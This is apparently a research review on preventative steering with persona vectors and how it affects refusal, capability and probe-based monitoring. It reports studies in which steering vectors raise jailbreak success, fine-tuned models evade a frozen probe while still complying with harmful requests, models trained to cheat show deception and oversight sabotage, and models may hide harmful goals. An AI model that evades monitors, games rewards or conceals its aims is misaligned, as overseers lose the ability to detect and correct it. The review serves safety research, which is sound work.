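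If steering kept the model from learning the trait, the steered version should stay well behaved when trained on either harmless dataset, and should take at least as many steps as the original to become misaligned when trained on the flawed legal advice. If steering only hid the trait, misalignment might return during training on correct medical answers, or after a few bad examples that have little effect on the original. With five seeds, there would be 25 runs in the first stage and 150 in the second. At about 15 minutes each, they would take roughly 44 GPU-hours. Repeating them on Llama-3.1-8B, where steering gave weaker protection against the evil trait, would double that.

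## Effects on refusal, capability and monitoring

A model's traits all share the same residual stream, so training with one trait's vector may also change traits the developer didn't mean to change. The most worrying of these is refusal of harmful requests, which early work on preventative steering didn't test. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) used MMLU and trait scores to look for side effects, and limited their conclusion to what MMLU measures.

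### Refusal after preventative steering

The audit by Tang and colleagues fills part of this gap. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination, while steering with the matching vector at coefficients from 0 to 3. They then tested the models on three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often attacks succeed, StrongREJECT scores how much an answer helps with a harmful request, and XSTest includes unsafe prompts that a model should refuse.

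| Vector and data | Model | Attack success, coefficient 0 (%) | Attack success, coefficient 3 (%) | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
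| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

Steering with the hallucination vector made all three models refuse far more harmful requests but left most of the hallucination in place. Most of the fall in attack success came at steering coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96, so a reduction in hallucination can't explain why the models became safer.

The effect varied by model and benchmark. On Llama, attack success fell to a minimum of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose again. On the two Qwen models, scores on HarmBench and StrongREJECT approached zero, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25–30% for the 7B model and 37–43% for the 14B model. The Qwen models were therefore not refusing everything, which would have brought XSTest compliance near zero too. The steered models may still have become somewhat more cautious,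 as Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often they refuse harmless requests.

With the sycophancy vector, the benchmarks gave conflicting results on every model. On Llama, HarmBench got worse while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, StrongREJECT fell from 17% to 5% and XSTest rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. HarmBench did not change on the 14B model, so a developer who ran only that benchmark would have missed both shifts. Tang and colleagues call the sycophancy shifts modest, which seems too mild for a 17-point rise in XSTest compliance.

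The usual capability checks did not detect any of these effects. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. These checks also don't detect other side effects, such as strong steering keeping a model from learning harmless habits.

Each result comes from one run and has no confidence interval, so a change as small as Llama's 3.7 points on HarmBench could be chance. The large drops under hallucination steering are less likely to be chance because they appear on three models. The 14B results might change if the layer were selected by experiment instead of scaled from the 7B model's layer. Tang and colleagues did not test the steered models against attacks designed to defeat them.

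### The baseline set by the fine-tuning data

Without steering (a coefficient of 0), attack success was more than 40 points higher after training on hallucinated answers than after training on sycophantic ones in all three comparisons. Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination data alone seem to weaken refusal, and that much of the apparent safety gain from steering may come from offsetting this effect.

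It isn't obvious why training on invented facts would weaken refusal. Perhaps a model that learns to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer, also learns not to decline. If so, anything that slows learning from the data would protect refusal, and the hallucination vector may protect it this way without any special connection to safety.

With the strongest hallucination steering, Llama still complied more often than its sycophancy-trained counterpart (22.0% against 8.2%), which looks like partial repair of refusal. Both Qwen models complied much less often than their sycophancy-trained counterparts. Steering might have raised their refusal above its original level, or the sycophancy data might have eroded refusal as well. Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so the audit doesn't show which is right. Running them would take little compute.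 It would also help to train on the same data with a random vector of the same length, because a similar fall in attack success would show that the effect isn't specific to hallucination.

### Overlap between trait vectors and refusal

The other proposed cause is that a trait vector can point partly against the model's refusal direction, so adding the vector also pushes the model away from refusing. Researchers can compute the refusal direction in the same way as a persona vector, by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

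In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested how steering affects refusal in six finished models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They added vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none chosen for a link to refusal, and measured attack success on 100 harmful requests. They also tried two simple attacks: an instruction not to apologise or refuse, and a required opening sentence. Depending on the vector, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. On Qwen2.5-14B, the self-awareness vector alone raised it from 4% to 42%, and adding an attack raised it to 80%.

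The meaning of a trait predicted its effect poorly. Vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights both made models safer, though the second also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. Under the opening-sentence attack, the correlation between this cosine and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line predicts that a vector with a cosine of −0.2 raises attack success about 25 points more per unit of steering coefficient than one with a cosine of zero.

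Li and colleagues then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15–25% on the five larger models and 11% on the smallest. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. The cosine with the refusal direction therefore predicts the side effect well, but the component along that direction accounts for only a small part of it, much as the gradient along the evil vector accounted for only part of preventative steering's protection.

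### From a finished model to training

Li and colleagues added vectors during inference. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and then removes it, leaving only the weight changes made in response to it, so the side effect may have the opposite sign.

In the two-number example, the persona vector is (3, 4). If the refusal direction is (−1, 0), the dot product is −3, so adding the vector to a finished model moves the activation 3 units away from refusal. If the vector is instead added during training and the weights compensate fully, they move the activation by (−3, −4), which is 3 units toward refusal. Once the developer removes the vector, the model refuses more than before.

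Li and colleagues found that sycophancy vectors oppose refusal, so under the overlap account, preventative steering with one should make the finished model safer. HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores both improved on Qwen2.5-7B, but the HarmBench score got slightly worse on Llama. Tang and colleagues didn't report how far their vectors overlap with refusal, so the account is hard to test on their models. Overlap might also explain the hallucination results, but the data may instead have eroded refusal.

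The inference-time work suggests that trait vectors used in training can also easily contain a refusal component, and that computing a vector's cosine with the refusal direction is an easy way to spot the risk. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to training, and the sign may not either. The vectors are also computed differently. Li and colleagues compared activations at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, whereas a persona vector averages activations over whole written answers, so a developer would have to measure the overlap again.

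### Removing the safety cost from the vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to find a better direction to delete. Their method, CAST, keeps the deletion formula, v − (r·v)r, but learns the unit direction r instead of using the known refusal direction. It searches for the r that most increases the probability of refusal words on harmful requests, subject to two limits:

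- On prompts that bring out the trait, the cleaned vector must produce nearly the same output as the original vector.
- On harmless prompts, it must not make refusal words more likely than they are in the unsteered model.

Each limit's weight in the loss rises while the vector breaks the limit and falls while the vector stays within it. Li and Kasneci cleaned vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success in percent at a coefficient of 1, averaged over the three vectors and seven attack conditions. The method had not used three of these conditions when learning r.

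| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction deleted | Learned direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The cleaned vectors averaged 88% to 113% of the original steering effect, depending on the model. On prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by about 50 points and the steering effect reversed.

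Li and Kasneci conclude that steering's harm to safety is largely separable from its useful effect. Their results support this for inference-time steering, though attack success on both Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate, so the cleaned vectors strengthened refusal rather than leaving it unchanged.

In their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, under the attack that forbids refusals, the original vectors raised attack success by 36.7 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 13.2 points at −1.5. Overlap with a single direction does not seem to fully explain this result, because adding a vector and subtracting it should then have opposite effects on refusal.

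Nobody appears to have tried preventative steering with a cleaned vector, and the sign problem is a reason for caution. CAST selects for what the model does while the vector is present. If part of the safety gain in Tang and colleagues' hallucination runs came from the weights compensating for a push against refusal, a cleaned vector would remove both the push and that part of the gain. For now, running several safety benchmarks on the finished model is a more reliable precaution.

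### The objection about monitoring

Another worry is that training on a model's internals could make them less useful for monitoring. Researchers hope to use probes and similar tools to check whether a model that behaves well is lying or scheming. Such a check is most convincing if training never used it. If developers train on the internal signal, a reassuring result afterwards may only show that training changed the signal. Mowshowitz (2025) called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

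Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also worked on concept ablation, disputes the taboo in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify using internals, such as that the model should not act well only because it knows someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final check that critics want to protect.

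One commenter replied that the objection depends on keeping a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check earlier stages, first the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but training on activations leaves no earlier stage to check. The commenter also expected companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone had already proved that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that breaking a linear probe may leave other detectors working.

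Nanda's list of ways to use internals in training includes three that the slogan does not distinguish. A developer can include a probe's output in the loss and backpropagate through the probe. The developer can instead use the output as a reward, without backpropagating through the probe. The third option is to alter the activations, by adding a steering vector or removing a direction, and leave the loss unchanged.

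The first two methods directly reward a low reading, so training can improve the loss by lowering the reading without changing the behaviour. A fixed vector doesn't create this incentive, because the loss still depends only on the recorded tokens. Nanda argues that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If the model can fit its data without the unwanted trait, an intervention only has to make the trait a harder solution than the alternative. But if fitting the data requires the trait, training will favour changes that bypass the intervention.

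### Experiments on training against probes

A 2026 study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as almost the only training signal. At each step the model writes answers, a probe reads the activations, and the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

Here z is the probe's reading, positive for harmful text, and the KL penalty applies to ordinary text. The researchers trained two models that comply with harmful requests, one of them a Llama-3-8B from which they had removed refusal. They froze the probe in one condition and, in another, kept training it after every step so that it followed the model's changing activations.

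With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero while the models went on complying, with StrongREJECT scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the probe computes

z = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 5.3

The average harmful activation, (5, 6), gives a probe reading of 2.5, and the average harmless one, (2, 2), gives −2.5. If training shifts every activation by (−2.4, −3.2), the readings become −1.5 and −6.5, and the loss on both is zero. The harmful and harmless activations are still as far apart as before, so a new probe with a different cut-off would separate them perfectly. The researchers found much the same pattern in the real models, where both sets of activations moved together past the probe's fixed boundary.

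Updating the probe during training prevents this escape. With updates, harmful compliance fell substantially, while scores on general tasks stayed close to their original levels. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over the run. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

However, the models didn't learn to refuse. At most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, especially on Mistral, as also happened with circuit breakers. The models trained for honesty still gave coherent answers, and they challenged false premises.

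To test whether probes could still detect these traits after training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. After training with updated probes, AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 in the original models) and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 in the original models). Nanda had expected repeated updating to be the riskier option because it pressures the model to become unreadable to any probe. The result so far is evidence against his prediction, but the runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps. When the researchers fitted each new probe from scratch instead of updating the old one, harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers.

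The main test also used labelled answers collected before training, so it measures whether the trained model still recognises harmful or dishonest text. This is easier than detecting the model's own lies. On the honesty benchmark's own questions, the new probes scored only 0.69–0.72, but the original model's score was only slightly higher, at 0.73.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways of using a probe to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The first adds the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss while the model trains on toxic comments. The second has the model write five answers to each comment, then trains it to prefer the one the probe rates least toxic over the one it rates most toxic. The gradient passes through the probe only in the first method.

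Training on the comments raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty had little effect. Preference training cut the share from 23% to 14% when the probe chose the answers, and to 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose them. But new probes fitted afterwards scored 0.926 on the probe-trained model and only 0.770 on the classifier-trained one. If this result holds up, training on text can damage monitoring more than training on a probe does. The evidence is weak because it comes from one seed and 100 test prompts, and the classifier-trained model also wrote fewer toxic answers for a new probe to detect.

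Other results varied with the probe design or training set-up. Wehner and Fritz cite 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models learned to evade linear probes in reinforcement learning but not two more robust designs. They also cite Cundy and Gleave, whose training with lie detectors produced honest models in some set-ups and evasive ones in others.

### What a fixed vector does to a monitor

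Preventative steering can make a monitor's reading misleading even though the training loss contains no probe. Grant and colleagues' steered model, for example, had a low evil projection but still gave evil answers. Steering affected the reading much as training against a frozen probe does.

Steering puts weaker pressure on the reading, though, because the pressure fades during training and the model gains nothing by making the trait harder to detect in general. A new probe fitted to the steered model should therefore work about as well as one fitted after frozen-probe training, where AUROC for harmfulness stayed within 0.03 of the original. This is inferred from a different method, since none of the steering experiments by Grant, Kaczér, Riché, Tang and their colleagues seems to have tested it.

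Circuit breakers probably affect monitors more. A probe trained before rerouting, on the layers that are later rerouted, would receive activations unlike any in its training data, though a probe on an earlier layer that rerouting barely changes might still work.

A developer who wants an independent check on a trait after preventative steering should not rely on the vector used in training. Fitting a new probe to the finished model is better, but it requires labelled examples, which are the hardest part to get for a trait such as deception.

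## Whether a change along a trait direction is a change of motivation

A developer who steers a model during training chooses a direction in its activations and hopes to shape its character. The argument that this should work has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fine-tuning often teaches a trait by shifting the model's activations along a direction.
2. That direction produces the trait in many situations, including ones unlike the training data.
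3. Controlling the direction therefore controls something broader than particular outputs.

If both premises hold, the developer controls a disposition, but the argument needs a further step to reach a motivation.

### How fine-tuning can teach a vector

The clearest evidence that a model can learn a trait as a shift in one direction comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loves cats and had it write number sequences. They removed any sequence that hinted at cats and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose cats 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

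They then compared two average shifts in activations on number prompts:

teacher vector = original model with the cat prompt − original model with a neutral prompt

student vector = student with the neutral prompt − original model with the neutral prompt

The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but it stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers that the model wrote under a neutral prompt. Some similarity could come from the number task itself, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part shared by the vectors for different traits. After this subtraction, each student vector still closely matched its own teacher's vector and was mostly unrelated to the others.

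Interventions support a causal role for these vectors. When the researchers deleted the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students learned almost none of the preference. Students acquired the preference when the researchers steered the teacher with the vector and left out the cat prompt. In a trained student, resetting the component along the student vector to its original value removed more than half of the preference, so the rest must have some other basis.

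Learning the vector helps the student predict the numbers. Adding the teacher vector to the original model at half strength lowered its loss on the numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the cat prompt.

Students also copy random steering vectors. When the teacher generated its numbers while steered with one, the student's activations shifted along the same vector, with a cosine above 0.5 within 1,000 steps. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned a preference for an animal only if steering could already produce that preference in the original model. Fine-tuning can therefore shift a model's activations along almost any direction, but the shift produces a trait only if the model already uses that direction for a trait.

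These results depend on how the student is trained. The preference transferred with LoRA and Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradients. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, and the preference did not transfer. It also did not transfer in any of three models when training updated every weight. Grant and colleagues used LoRA in their preventative steering experiments too, so the findings probably apply better to those experiments than to cases where a developer trains the whole model.

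Number sequences are also unusual data because they contain little about cats except the vector's faint effects, so a student has few other ways to learn the preference. Evil answers show the trait openly and give the model many ways to learn it at once. This may be why removing the gradient along the evil vector barely reduced the trait in Grant and colleagues' undefended model. Fine-tuning often moves activations along a trait direction, but a model can learn the trait without using that direction.

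### What an extracted direction does elsewhere

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a direction matters outside the data it came from. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then added three times this average difference to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25 while the model read a new request and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code.

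The table shows the percentage of requests that received a coherent harmful answer on StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. Without steering, the original model gave no such answers.

| Code in training | Fine-tuned model, StrongREJECT | Fine-tuned model, HEx-PHI | Original with vector, StrongREJECT | Original with vector, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 19.8 | 28.7 | 23.3 | 35.3 |
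| Secure | 9.9 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A vector computed only from coding requests made the model help with disinformation and illegal goods. Insecure-code vectors had a similar effect in five other models, with rates from 11% to 62%. Vectors from bad medical, financial and sports advice also had a similar effect in the 27B model. The steered models' harmful answers contained less stray code than the fine-tuned models' did, so the vector transferred harmful behavior more effectively than the subject of coding.

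Fine-tuning on secure code weakened refusals somewhat, but the vector from that model produced no harmful answers, so the average shift doesn't capture everything that fine-tuning changed. The effect of the insecure-code vector doesn't reduce to a single direction. When Cao and colleagues projected the vectors onto one dimension, harmful answers fell to zero. With ten dimensions, the rate on StrongREJECT was 13.4%.

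Cao and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the scores measure how readily the model complies. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, the model gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Models usually refuse at the start of an answer, so steering the request and the first few tokens is also a good way to prevent a refusal.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used open-ended questions to study persona features, which makes their work better evidence of a broad trait. They found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on misalignment tests. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model passed the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.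 The feature can therefore reveal a disposition that a particular test misses.

Different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not reduce its factual accuracy, whereas adding a sarcasm feature made it less accurate. Misalignment may therefore be several traits rather than one.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. The researchers compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice and, for each model, chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or safety. About a fifth of these features produced misalignment when added to the models trained on harmless advice. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature raised the share of misaligned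 answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never produced misalignment, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the activations.

However, the features that best produced misalignment did not always remove it best. The strongest features in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently correct the misaligned models across subjects. A direction can therefore produce a trait without being the one a particular fine-tuned model relies on. So a vector's ability to make a model evil is only partial evidence that preventative steering with it will block the evil that a given dataset teaches.

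### Four readings of a trait direction

The evidence so far supports the claim that a change along a trait direction changes the model's dispositions. But the direction could produce a broad pattern of behaviour by representing a style of speech, a character the model portrays, a readiness to comply, or a goal. The model would behave differently under each of these explanations in situations that ordinary trait tests don't cover.

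| Reading | Long tasks | Unobserved settings | Self-description | Conflicts between aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of speech | Wording changes, decisions don't | Same wording | Tone changes, content doesn't | No effect on the choice |
| Character | Acts in role while the context suggests it | Acts as the character would | Describes itself as the character | Chooses as the character would |
| Readiness to comply | Carries out harmful steps on request, starts none | No change without a request | Little change | Favours the user's request |
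| Goal | Keeps pursuing the outcome after setbacks | Pursues it more openly | May hide the goal | Gives up other things for it |

A vector may carry more than one of these, and which ones may depend on the trait. For example, a vector for pirate speech mostly changes style, but it could also make the model claim to be a pirate.

Some vectors change decisions, so a change of style can't explain the effects of all of them. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, a model with $100 to divide gave another player $15 on average, and steering with the altruism vector raised this to $55. The model can't keep the money it gives away, so the experiment tests a simple conflict between aims, though a language model loses nothing by giving away imaginary dollars.

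The forgiveness vector in the same study behaved more like a style than a motivation. In several games, including one in which the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, stronger steering made the model's explanations sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent small sums, around $30, as a cautious first step. A judge that read only the explanations would have concluded that steering made the model more forgiving, when its choices showed the opposite.

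Vectors can also change what a model does with software tools, but the change may not match the trait a vector is named for. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, including persistence and tool use. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector raised a measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. Zeng and colleagues likewise prefer to picture traits as a map rather than a set of separate sliders, because two steerable traits can interfere with each other, while traits the model already shows tend to hold steady.

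A readiness to comply would explain most of Cao and colleagues' results. It doesn't explain the effects of the persona features, since the steered models produced harmful ideas that the prompts hadn't asked for. Steering with one feature in Gemma 2 9B produced declarations such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me" in response to an open-ended question.

*A portrayed character* fits those answers better. The toxic persona feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. Under the strongest feature in Vetter and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant but sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical. Such a disclaimer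 would be odd from a model trying to cause harm, but it makes sense if the model is playing a character.

Models' descriptions of themselves give mixed evidence. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, some misaligned and some trained to behave well again. Models that gave more harmful answers also rated themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79, which is hard to explain as a change of style alone. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some models give harmful answers and still identify as aligned. Even these models rated themselves as somewhat misaligned, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 for the original model. Both studies used fine-tuned models without steering, and neither can rule out a harmful goal, because a model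 with such a goal might have a reason to deny it.

### Preferences that depend on the character

The closest test of the *goal* reading measures what a model chooses. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B two tasks and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they fitted a score to each task, so that a task with a higher score usually wins, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations:

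predicted score = w·h + b

They call w the preference vector, and it predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. To test whether it also affects choices, they added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the added vector. A random direction had no effect.

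The meaning of the preference vector depends on the model's persona. With no persona prompt, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same subjects. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. A probe on a separate text-encoding model did not show this reversal, so the wording of the prompt alone doesn't seem to explain it. In open-ended conversation, adding the preference vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil, but it did not make the ordinary assistant measurably more evil.

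These results suggest that the model internally represents how good an option is, and that the active character largely determines which options count as good. If so, preventative steering may change the character a model adopts by default without changing how it evaluates options for other characters. A prompt that brought back the evil character would then also bring back its preferences, which is consistent with traits returning after inoculation. However, the experiments cover only single choices between tasks, and a goal in the full sense would also affect how the model responds to obstacles.

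Whether changing the character would change the model's motivation depends on what else is inside the network. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training data, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It contrasts two views of what lies behind the Assistant. One is that the network has its own aims and its own reasons for playing the character. The other is that the network works like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims beyond producing plausible text.

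On the operating-system view, a lasting change to the character would change whatever motivation there is, while on the other view it might change only the performance. A summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond those of its characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same across personas and found no clear sign of them. This is some evidence against hidden aims, but a probe trained on choices between single tasks might miss an aim that those tasks don't involve.

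The main gaps in the evidence are still long tasks and unobserved settings. The preventative steering studies mostly score single answers, which can't separate the four readings. Suppose a model reviews a user's business plan, then helps carry it out over fifty steps, and a flaw it notices at step 3 will ruin the plan at step 40. A model with only a flattering style would praise the plan but fix the flaw. A model playing the role of a flatterer might leave the flaw alone, at least until the technical work made it drop the role. A model that wanted the user's approval might fix the flaw without mentioning it, or hide the failure when it came. Running this task on models with and without preventative steering, and varying whether the user can see the model's work, would show more about motivation than another set of trait scores.

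### Whether steering is an alternative to grading text

Most methods for shaping a model's character depend on someone judging its answers. Preventative steering might avoid this. The developer chooses a vector once and can reuse it on any dataset without finding the bad examples or rating each answer, and can therefore influence what the model learns from text that nobody has checked. Random vectors gave almost no protection, so the choice of vector matters far more than simply disturbing the model's representations.

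Fine-tuning still trains the model to predict recorded text, so the examples determine most of what it learns. Most of the protection in Grant and colleagues' experiments did not depend on the gradient along the chosen vector, so developers have less control over the direction of learning than the method appears to give them. Researchers also choose the steering coefficient by training several models and having a judge rate the models' answers.

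*VSPO* (2026) combines steering with grading in reinforcement learning by adding steering vectors to GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Steering makes the attempts more varied, and the reward still determines which ones training reinforces. Steering has a smaller role here than if it replaced the judge, but this approach might avoid the failure that Kaczér and colleagues saw when they steered every attempt in the same way.

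Preventative steering is therefore best described as moving the grading from every training example to the answers used to build the vector and to the finished model. This can save a lot of work. *Persona Vectors in Games* built each vector from at most 500 answers, while the datasets in the emergent misalignment experiments have about 6,000 examples each. The vector also doesn't have to be rebuilt for the next dataset.

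### Who judges the vector

The accuracy of a persona vector depends on how well the judge model sorts the answers used to build it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, GPT-4.1-mini rated both those answers and the steered model's answers. The paper acknowledges that this could be circular, since the same rating mistakes could shape the vector and then hide its faults when the steered model is evaluated.

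Averaging protects the vector against random mistakes. Suppose the two groups are the same size and a fraction p of each, chosen at random, belongs in the other. With v for the correct difference of means, the computed vector is

v′ = (1 − 2p)v

If 20% of the answers are in the wrong group, v′ is 0.6v. The persona vector (3, 4) becomes (1.8, 2.4), which points the same way but is shorter, and the developer can compensate with a larger coefficient. So a judge that is too unreliable to grade individual answers might still be good enough to build a vector.

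Systematic mistakes don't average out. Suppose a developer wants a vector for lying. Honest answers have average activations of (1, 3), clumsy lies (5, 3) and skilful lies (5, 7). The model wrote some skilful lies under the instruction to be honest, and the judge failed to notice them, so the "honest" group is half honest answers and half skilful lies. Its mean is (3, 5). The "lying" group contains only clumsy lies, which gives

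v = (5, 3) − (3, 5) = (2, −2)

The dot product with this vector is 4 for clumsy lies and −4 for both honest answers and skilful lies, so the vector separates out only the lies that the judge can detect. Steering with it during training might prevent clumsy lying but not skilful lying, and the method would then appear to have worked when evaluated with the same judge.

This matters most where people can't check the work. If nobody can tell a sound research result from a convincing fake, more answers will only give a more precise measurement of the judge's mistake. A vector might still help if skilful lies share part of their internal pattern with clumsy ones. In the example they do, since the first number is 5 for both, but the faulty sorting hid this. A developer who left out the hard-to-judge answers would get (5, 3) − (1, 3) = (4, 0), which separates both kinds of lie from honest answers.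 Building vectors from easy cases and testing them on hard ones is probably the best approach for such traits, but it works only if easy and hard cases share a direction.

Other ways of finding a direction rely less on judged answers. Cao and colleagues subtract one model's activations from another's, which requires a dataset known to be harmful but no ratings. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature among the 100 that increased most on the training data, even without using their misalignment questions. But people or models still have to interpret the features, and most of those that Vetter and colleagues chose based on their descriptions did not produce misalignment.

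Gilg and colleagues' use of choices suggests another source. A developer could sort a model's runs by what the model did, such as whether it wrote code that passes hidden tests, instead of by how its explanation reads. For sabotage or deception, someone would still have to set up tasks where the right outcome is known in advance.
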